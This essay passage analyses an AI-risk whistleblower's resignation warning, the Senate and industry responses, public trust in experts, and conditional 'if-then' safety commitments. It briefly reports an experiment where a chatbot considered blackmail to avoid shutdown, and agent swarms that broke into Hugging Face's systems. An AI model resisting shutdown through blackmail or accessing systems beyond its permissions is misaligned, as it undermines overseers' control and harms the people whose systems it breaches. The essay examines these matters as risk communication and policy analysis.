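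Those figures count views, not people, and a view can mean that somebody scrolled past. They still suggest that Coxon's post reached well beyond sympathisers. Readers reposted it about once per thousand views, compared with about five times for Sharma's, as one would expect if most people who saw Coxon's post had no particular interest in AI safety.

One explanation for the warning's reach is that insiders backed Coxon. In paddo's account, Leike and Sharma's employers stayed silent, while Coxon's claim about private fears became a disclosure once people with jobs to lose confirmed it. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they privately think after seeing that others think it too. The Center for AI Safety had hoped for something similar from its 2023 statement. Hubinger replied early enough that his endorsement could have contributed to the reach. But by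 10 September his post had 37 million views and Coxon's had more than 150 million, so probably several people saw only the warning on X for every person who saw the endorsement, though news reports would have told some of them about it.

A second explanation is that the public was ready to listen. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In Lambert's account, the public became more receptive after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids flow. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, likewise says the break-in gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong, and also points to their worries about jobs and data centres.

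This fits the comparison with Leike and Sharma, who both posted before the incidents. It doesn't explain why Coxon also did so much better than the employees' letter in July, which followed the same incidents and had more than a thousand insiders, far more senior names and a clearer request. Coxon had a personal story, a plain sentence about everyone dying, and a round of television interviews. In one, he told CBS News that AI development didn't look very different from *The Terminator*.

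Soares would presumably attribute the attention to the plain sentence. He may be right, and the contrast with the letter is some evidence that candour gets attention. But one case cannot show how much the sentence, the story and the interviews each contributed. Attention on social media is also very uneven, so the same thread might have received little notice if posted a week later.

### The launch, and what it changes

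The interviews led people to ask who had organised them. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting him, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes the stronger accusation that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either company and belonged to an organised network that knew how to handle the press. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

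Planning a launch doesn't make a claim false, and the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account were not speaking for his network. The point about his earlier views is stronger. Outsiders have much less reason to change their views when someone joins a laboratory believing that AI might kill everyone and leaves believing the same thing than when a sceptic joins and leaves terrified by what happens there. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach helped push him to speak, but this explains when he spoke more than why he holds his opinion.

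Other attacks were weaker. Critics said that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks. Accounts of his time there conflict, and paddo gives both four months and a July starting date, which cannot both be right. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, points out that Coxon had previously spent more than two years at OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but defended him against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

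Some coverage erred in Coxon's favour. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduces him as a former safety researcher, though safety was not his speciality.

Coxon had a good answer, in his own case, to the suspicion that the warning was criti-hype (criticism that doubles as advertising). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

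### No receipts and no request

Forlini thought the thread would create more anxiety than change. Coxon had not pointed to a project that somebody could shut down, published emails showing that executives had ignored a warning sign, named a leader who should resign, or proposed a law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and of giving no specific instances of negligence.

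This criticism is largely fair with regard to evidence. An insider could have supported a claim like "Neither company is acting responsibly" with details, but Coxon gave none. Coxon may have faced legal obstacles, since employees who publish internal documents risk breaking confidentiality agreements. *A Right to Warn* asked companies to set up protected channels for this reason. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report serious dangers, so a researcher with damaging documents has a better option than posting them on X.

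Forlini slightly overstates her case on remedies, because the thread did mention a temporary ban. But Coxon said only that such a ban "may" be necessary, without asking for one. He did not say who should impose it, when it should start, what would count as improving a model's capabilities, or how anyone would know when it could end.

A friend of Forlini's, an arts and culture reporter, messaged her group chat to ask about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Research on fear and efficacy would predict that someone who is alarmed but has nothing she can do about it will soon find a reason to stop thinking about the subject.

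Marcus objected to the central claim. He argued that AI company staff can testify to what their colleagues believe, but have no special knowledge of war or of how the world works outside technology. Even if a superintelligence had a motive to attack, he said, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he had never seen that argument made well. His request for a mechanism is fair. It counts against predictions of extinction much more than against predictions of lesser catastrophes, and Marcus himself thinks that AI poses many real risks.

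Security specialists interpreted that summer's events more narrowly. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He would not predict the future, but said that if the immediate problem is agents accessing systems they shouldn't, better security practice is an attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable. Existing defences are designed for human attackers, and she thought that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

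The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon would have done more good by staying and raising his concerns internally. In his reply, Hubinger publicly said much the same thing as Coxon, and gave a numerical estimate, while still working at Anthropic.

### Three weeks in the Senate

American politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had warned that regulation would put America behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty.

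The most promising option was a bill that Cruz was already negotiating with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Early on 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), on the news site Semafor, reported that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. That was less than a day and a half after Coxon's first post, which is too little time to negotiate a bill, so the talks must have been well advanced before he resigned. By the next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the talks faced difficulties because the negotiators disagreed over how far to go.

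Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, set out for Reuters on 14 September what they were discussing:

- AI developers would have a *duty of care*, meaning that the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.
- The secretary could send government auditors to test the companies' products.
- The government could try to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.
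- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

This went much further than SB 53. The power to block a release is close to a provision of SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed two years earlier. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, a problem that SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" had also raised. Yet Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was taking part in the talks and told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without losing the AI race. His involvement is some evidence against the view that extinction warnings frighten off mainstream politicians.

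The fourth item should worry people who favour small steps. If the bill had passed in a hurry with a strong ban on state laws and a weak duty of care, the country could have ended up with less protection than California already had.

President Trump said the same day that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a new law. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut".

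The talks continued regardless. On 19 September, KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) described Klobuchar's proposal as still under negotiation. Five days later, Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reported a separate, smaller measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies.

Some early reports wrongly described a bill that both parties had agreed on and co-sponsored. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Semafor that the talks were at a standstill and that their committee would do nothing before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the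 arrival of the new Congress in January. September ended with a signed accord, but it was voluntary and lasts only as long as its signatories want it to. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law of the kind the senators had discussed.

The reported obstacles were disagreement over how far to go, a president who saw no need for a law and an approaching election. Nobody in the talks seems to have dismissed the warning. Cruz found the risk frightening and still could not agree on a text, so believing the warning was not enough even among the negotiators. It is hard to imagine much more alarm than there was that week, though supporters of the agenda argument may be right that more would have overcome these obstacles. The negotiators were stuck on what to do, which Coxon had left open.

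Attention also faded quickly. By the first morning or so, Coxon's post had already received at least 59 percent of the views it would have by 13 September. A campaign with a finished bill might have used those few days better.

### What happened to public opinion

A view count doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Even if pollsters asked the same question before and after 8 September, the difference in answers would also reflect everything else that happened in between.

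Concern was already rising. In June 2026, before either company disclosed its break-ins, a slim majority of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. These two results are not evidence of a rise since June, because the polls asked different questions. Someone can be more excited than concerned about AI and still want it to slow down, so most adults may already have thought in June that it was developing too fast.

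Journalists thought the mood had changed. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old but people were more afraid than before. The country singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take Coxon seriously. This suggests that the warning reached people who don't follow AI, and the earlier experiments suggest that some of them would have raised their estimate of the danger a little. None of this gives reason to think that the change lasted or that many people acted on it.

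### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. It began with AI that improves itself and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face, two of the worries behind Coxon's resignation. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon's and Amodei's remedies differed widely. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving AI. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and described a company that would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. paddo concluded that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing, that his agreement had changed nothing, and that the two men really disagreed about who should be in control.

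AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday 14 September, after the leaders of several of the largest companies had called for slower development. Sam Altman, citing AI safety, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. A few days earlier, Marcus had complained that every time people say AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists invest billions more. The markets moved the other way this time, but one day's trading is weak evidence of where money will go in the long run.

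Amodei made the larger commitment in a second essay on 30 November. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

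This was more than paddo had expected and could cost Anthropic money, but it was much less than Coxon had in mind. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI may develop, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect was small because Anthropic had postponed only one training run, while its rivals and much of its own research carried on. The delay might still be worthwhile if the security improvements are real.

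### What the warning caused

Most of what followed had begun before Coxon resigned, and the dates help to separate the two.

| Development | Already under way on 8 September? | What the warning plausibly added |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's public estimate | No, he was replying to Coxon | Nearly all of it |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | Yes, a bill seemed close by 10 September | About a week of urgency |
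| Sanders's bill to pause AI | Yes, he was already drafting it | A larger audience |
| Amodei's first essay | Partly, as Anthropic co-founders had signed the July letter on pacing | Perhaps its timing and tone |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | No public sign of it | Hard to trace |

The thread's influence is hardest to judge in the case of Amodei's first essay. It appeared only four days after the thread, and several chief executives spoke up in the same days, which would have taken some preparation. "Pacing" was also the word that the employees had used in July, and shortly before the essay came out, Anthropic had said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Amodei would therefore probably have published something like it that autumn anyway. Without Coxon, though, he would have had no occasion to tell a television audience that he mostly agreed with a man who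 had just resigned in protest.

The incidents probably did more than the thread to cause the policy response. They came first, prompted both open letters, and appear in Amodei's essay and in Coxon's own account of why he spoke. Without Coxon, there would probably still have been a Senate negotiation, and it would probably still have failed. Coxon might not have posted the thread if the Hugging Face break-in hadn't happened, or it might have drawn only a few million views, as Leike's did.

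## What builds and damages public trust in experts over the long run

In a poll taken three weeks after Coxon's thread, 73 percent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). At least 47 percent must therefore have both that concern and little or no trust in the leaders, several of whom had just called for slower development.

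People can therefore take a danger seriously without trusting the profession that warns of it. A speaker can even gain credibility while reducing trust in the whole profession. Coxon probably gained credibility by giving up his shares, but he also told the public that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, which gave it little reason to trust those who work there.

### Competence, honesty and good will

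Trust has at least three parts. People ask whether an expert knows the subject, would tell them the truth, and cares what happens to them. A skilled mechanic who invents faults, for example, has the knowledge but lacks the honesty and concern.

Scientists in general do fairly well on all three. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. Scientists scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity and 3.55 for good will. They scored lowest, 3.33, on a fourth measure, openness to other people's views. Only 57 percent of people thought most scientists were honest, but most of the others chose the midpoint, and 11 percent thought them dishonest.

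AI researchers are a different matter, at least in the United States. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, put the same questions to a national panel about several kinds of scientist. These are the scores out of five from February 2025:

| Rating | Scientists in general | AI scientists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
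| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 2.97 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 3.19 | 2.67 | 0.52 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists, but doubt their honesty and whose interests they serve. More evidence of technical ability, such as another gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, won't ease those doubts. Their ratings barely changed from the previous year, although many more people had started using chatbots.

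In the same panel, distrust of AI scientists was not yet a partisan issue in early 2025, which is better news for advocates. Liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, and climate scientists 1.32 points higher, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59 percent distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly, and 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate it. Yet 86 percent told Quinnipiac in September that companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may account for some of the difference.

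Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm, which had hardly changed since March despite a summer of break-ins and the most widely read extinction warning ever. The question wasn't about extinction, so this doesn't show that the warning had no effect. It does suggest that people's general opinion of AI is harder to change than you would expect from the view counts.

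More trust isn't always better. If AI researchers are hiding something, people ought to distrust them. Advocates should want the public to trust experts who deserve it, so it's fair to discuss an expert's motives.

### Is the warning also an advertisement?

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel popularised the word *criti-hype* in 2021. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, applies the idea to Coxon's warning. He argues that AI companies are worth so much that investors need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. It also makes the product seem capable of routine tasks such as handling work emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. He thinks a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether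 or not the speaker means it to be.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone, and seldom asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims had come from. Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and that even frightening stories about AI add to it. Critics also say such stories draw attention away from present harms, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provided little evidence of this among individual readers.

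The usual reply is that people who give up their shares or ask for their own industry to slow down are unlikely to be marketing it.

Both sides are partly right, because they are arguing about different claims. One claim is that companies spread fear *deliberately* to raise their value. Several kinds of evidence bear on that:

- *Advertisements.* A company that thought extinction sold products would presumably mention it in its commercials. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.
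- *Private talk.* If the fear were a pose, staff would express more of it in public than among themselves. Coxon described the reverse, with executives toning it down for the press. Internal messages could settle this if a court ever made the companies produce them.
- *Pitches to investors.* A slide that presented extinction risk as a reason to buy shares would be strong evidence for criti-hype. The list of risks in a prospectus would be weak evidence either way, since lawyers put in everything they can think of.
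- *Sacrifice.* A request for restraint counts for more when it would cost the speaker more than its rivals. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down together may simply keep its lead.

The public evidence so far counts against a deliberate scheme, though the most useful documents are still private. The other claim is that even sincere warnings raise the companies' value. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the 2023 pause letter, but that investment also followed ChatGPT, which gave investors a much more obvious reason to spend. AI shares fell when executives called for slower development in September 2026. A proper test would compare investment after many warnings with investment after ordinary product news, and nobody appears to have done one.

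A sincere speaker can still have a conflict of interest. Someone who honestly believes that AI is dangerous, and that their own company is the safest one to build it, has found a reason to do what would also make them rich. An online discussion, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, describes how this looks from outside. People hear an executive say that AI might kill everyone, wait for "shut it down", and become suspicious when it doesn't come. One participant objected that there are many reasonable policies between a halt and cheering the companies on. That's true, but few listeners know those policies, and an executive who holds a middle position has to explain it. (The thread offers no survey evidence about what the public thinks, only its participants' impressions.)

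Pointing doubters to a respectable institution also doesn't help much if that institution relied on the people they already distrust. In October 2026, Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* described how a friend tried to persuade its writer with a report from RAND, the long-established American think tank. The writer found the report's recommendations sensible, but its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others whose values the writer thought highly questionable and whose reasoning seemed sloppy. The writer thus doubted both their good will and their competence, and accepted that the danger might be real but did not know whom to believe.

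Ten reports that rely on the same four thinkers provide much less confirmation than ten independent reports would, although shared sources don't show that their recommendations are wrong. Readers who notice the overlap will feel that somebody has tried to fool them. Advocates would do better to find people with no connection to the movement and publish their conclusions, even unwelcome ones.

### Paid messengers

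Some advocacy groups have instead looked for messengers people already like. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for online creators, including a former climate activist and someone who had recently switched from making videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

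ControlAI has a clear reason to pay for videos with other creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, the science channel of the writer Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million.

A paid video can still be true, and payment did not buy Green's agreement. He told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The risk to trust depends on what viewers know. They can allow for a sponsor whose name is on the screen, but they are less likely to know that a fellow had a quota to fill, and opponents will be eager to tell them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, already talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks has his own political committee, and the industry is spending heavily too, so neither side can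 object to money as such.

Competition for viewers can turn a narrow, checkable finding into a broader claim. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then found a detail deep in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who later learns that this was a laboratory test may feel tricked and blame the researchers as well as Spartz.

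### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists avoid policy altogether because they fear they will lose their reputation for fairness if they take a position. An experiment published in 2017 by John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues suggests that they worry too much. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and then each saw one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In different versions of the post, Wilson described new evidence, discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without specifying what kind, or argued for a particular measure.

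Wilson's credibility held up when he called for action, and even for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. Most of his advocacy did not noticeably reduce trust in the wider scientific community. These results fit the 68-country survey, in which only 23 percent of respondents opposed scientists' advocating specific policies.

The exception suggests people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. One case isn't enough to tell why nuclear power was different. Participants may have disliked nuclear power, or thought a climate scientist had no special knowledge of it. If they disliked it, an AI researcher risks little by supporting independent safety standards and more by supporting a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its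 safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down.

One of Kotcher's co-authors described the experiment's limits in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation. Participants saw only one post, not the interview. Wilson was an older white man who looked like most people's idea of a scientist, and he said nothing partisan. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. He also had no shares in a power company, whereas many of the best-known people who warn about AI have worked for the firms that build it.

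### Admitting uncertainty

Experts also worry that they will look incompetent if they admit how little they know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, one group read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third was told instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

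Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in those people by 0.21. On the BBC website, where some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1, neither kind of trust fell measurably. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, so the result may hold for disputed subjects too.

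*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid statistics and 10,519 people. However, averages can hide disagreement. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

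If this fails for the chance of extinction, the width of the range may not be the reason. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, reporting that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust when the best estimate was given too. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, while the median AI specialist's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about eight times the median superforecaster's. But unemployment is a fact about the present that statisticians measure by sampling, whereas estimates of extinction risk differ because experts disagree about how the world works. An audience could reasonably take that disagreement as a sign that none of them knows.

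An advocate should still give the range, because it is true, and explain where it comes from. The experiments give no reason to prefer "AI could kill us all", which is vaguer than any sentence they tested.

### Reassurance that failed

Some of the best-known losses of trust came from officials who said too little, though most of the debate about trust concerns experts who say too much.

British vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle, in 1986. Three years later a government working party judged the risk to humans "remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance without the warning, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in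 ten people. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE (mad cow disease) reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk to people was remote and feared an overreaction so much that they campaigned to prevent one. People felt betrayed when the truth came out. But the damage to trust in scientists did not last, if there was much to begin with. Ipsos polls found that 63 percent of Britons trusted scientists to tell the truth in 1997, and 83 percent did by 2017. The government set up a Food Standards Agency outside the agriculture ministry, which may have helped.

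The Italian city of L'Aquila had months of small tremors in early 2009, and a local technician alarmed residents by predicting earthquakes from radon gas. Officials called a meeting of leading seismologists on 31 March. In a recorded phone call, the head of the civil protection agency described it as a media operation to calm people. His deputy told a television interviewer there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that residents should relax with a glass of wine. A swarm of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though usually still improbable. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives said some victims would have slept outdoors, as local families traditionally did after tremors, if they had not heard the reassurance.

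In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and the deputy head of the country's Civil Protection Department of manslaughter over deaths in the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Before the earthquake, the deputy head had told the public that there was no danger. The scientists had not said this, but they let him speak for them. Judges later cleared the scientists and gave him a shorter, suspended sentence. The case is uncomfortable for critics of alarmism because his false reassurance was an attempt to counter a baseless earthquake warning.

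The third case is the US government's advice on masks during the coronavirus pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public from the virus and that health workers needed them. Many people asked why masks would protect a nurse but not a shopper. Five weeks later the government recommended cloth face coverings. By then officials had better evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which was a good reason to change the advice. The change would have been easier to accept if they had said at first that they weren't sure, and that hospitals needed the masks more than the public did.

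Pew found that 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, and 73 percent in autumn 2023. School closures, vaccines and party politics came in between, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to masks. The three cases are also famous because the reassurance failed. Officials who correctly tell people not to worry are rarely remembered, so these cases don't show that reassurance usually damages trust.

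People who prefer narrow claims can damage trust too. A developer that reports "very low" risk after a set of tests may be describing the tests accurately, while the public hears that the model is safe. If, as Coxon says, executives also fear extinction in private but play it down in interviews, a serious accident would leave people feeling much as the British did in 1996.

### A famine that did not come

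Paul Ehrlich made the opposite mistake in *The Population Bomb* (1968), when he forecast mass starvation for the 1970s. The book opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that no emergency programme could prevent the famine. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions he had predicted, and farmers increased the world's food supply faster than its population grew.

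Unlike the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug, Ehrlich could not say that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had said that nothing would prevent it. In 1980 he also bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years as they grew scarcer. Adjusted for inflation, all five became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. He did not change his general view. In 2009 he and his wife, Anne, conceded that *The Population Bomb* had got some details wrong, but wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it was too optimistic.

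There is surprisingly little sign that Ehrlich's forecasts harmed trust in environmental science as a whole. The United States passed most of its major environmental laws in the years after his book appeared. In late 2023, Walter and colleagues' panel rated the trustworthiness of climate scientists at 3.62 out of five, and a few months later it rated scientists in general at 3.60. Any damage may be concentrated among conservatives, who rate climate scientists much lower than liberals do and whose commentators still bring up Ehrlich. But fossil fuel companies and politicians gave conservatives many other reasons for doubt, so his forecasts may have mattered less as a cause of distrust than as an example to cite.

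### Certainty, interests and error

| Case | What the speaker was too sure of | What the audience was not told | When the speaker admitted the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| British beef | That beef was safe | How serious the consequences would be if ministers were wrong | 1996, after people had fallen ill |
| L'Aquila | That there was no danger | That officials had called the meeting to calm people | After the earthquake |
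| Masks | That masks did not protect the public | How weak the evidence was | Advice changed after five weeks |
| Ehrlich | That mass famine was unavoidable | Nothing known | Only in details |

False certainty is the only feature that all four cases clearly share, and in three of them the experts were offering reassurance. Four cases chosen for their fame can't prove much, but experiments by van der Bles and colleagues support the same conclusion, since experts who state a numerical range seem to lose very little trust. Hidden purposes made things worse at L'Aquila, and having them is the main accusation against AI companies. When experts don't admit an error, their opponents can keep citing it for fifty years.

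Either strategy can involve any of these faults. Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that everyone "will die" if anyone builds superintelligence sounds as certain as Ehrlich did, although that condition may never be met. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 percent" sounds less certain. A developer who calls a model safe because it passed last month's tests makes the same mistake as Gummer. A campaigner who asks for a reporting law without saying that they want a halt is hiding their purpose, even if the law is modest.

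## Tying a large risk to a checkable trigger

Two neighbours who disagree about whether a river will flood can still agree to leave if the water reaches a certain mark on the bridge. A *conditional commitment* applies this idea to AI through a promise or rule of the form "if this is observed, this measure follows". It lets advocates say openly that they fear extinction while asking for a burdensome measure only if something specific happens.

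A complete commitment settles four things in advance: the trigger, who measures it, the measure that follows, and who enforces it.

### If a model can do this

The fullest early account is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before. In his main example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably refuses to give such advice, even to someone determined to get it, and must store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

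Testing for this trigger directly would mean asking volunteers to make weapons, so testers can instead set laboratory tasks that are difficult in the same ways but use a harmless germ. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulation in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without the model, so that testers can compare how often they succeed. The cheapest test is a written biology exam. Answering exam questions is much easier than guiding someone through a weapons project, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model gets near the trigger.

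Karnofsky thought the idea would appeal to people who disagree about timing. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects little beyond the tests. The idea meets Lindblom's standard for a good policy because both people can support it without agreeing about AI.

By the time Karnofsky wrote, three companies had published frameworks of this kind:

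- OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" and promised not to develop any model further if it was still "critical" after safeguards.
- Anthropic set safety levels with stricter protections at each one, and promised to pause if it couldn't meet them.
- Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities, but decided case by case which protections each one called for.

Each company wrote its own trigger, ran or commissioned the tests and enforced the result on itself.

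In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to take over part of that job. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, they sought an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Suggested examples included AI copying itself without permission and controlling nuclear weapons. These prohibitions still need a rule for what happens when a model turns out to be able to violate them. Hinton, Bengio and others had proposed such rules in *Science* in 2024, and *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on their paper. The nearest recent step between governments, an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, does not prohibit anything.

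### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, calls the problem that these commitments try to solve the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, the report's 2026 edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, treats this as a matter of balancing early action against waiting.

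A conditional commitment eases the dilemma by splitting the decision in two. A government decides now what evidence would justify the expensive measure, and pays for it only if that evidence appears, though someone has to collect the evidence for this to work.

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors proposed policies for that purpose in a 2025 article in *Science*. Governments would encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Co-author Arvind Narayanan thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. His support for these measures still makes sense, because better evidence is useful whether the risk is large or small.

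Such policies don't commit anyone to act on the results, or set the threshold at which a result would be too dangerous. An advocate who fears a catastrophe should therefore also ask for a trigger, preferably before the evidence comes in, because people find it harder to agree on a threshold once they know who will fail it.

### One warning, translated

Nobody will be able to show that the warning "AI could escape human control within ten years" was wrong, even in 2036, because it uses the word "could".

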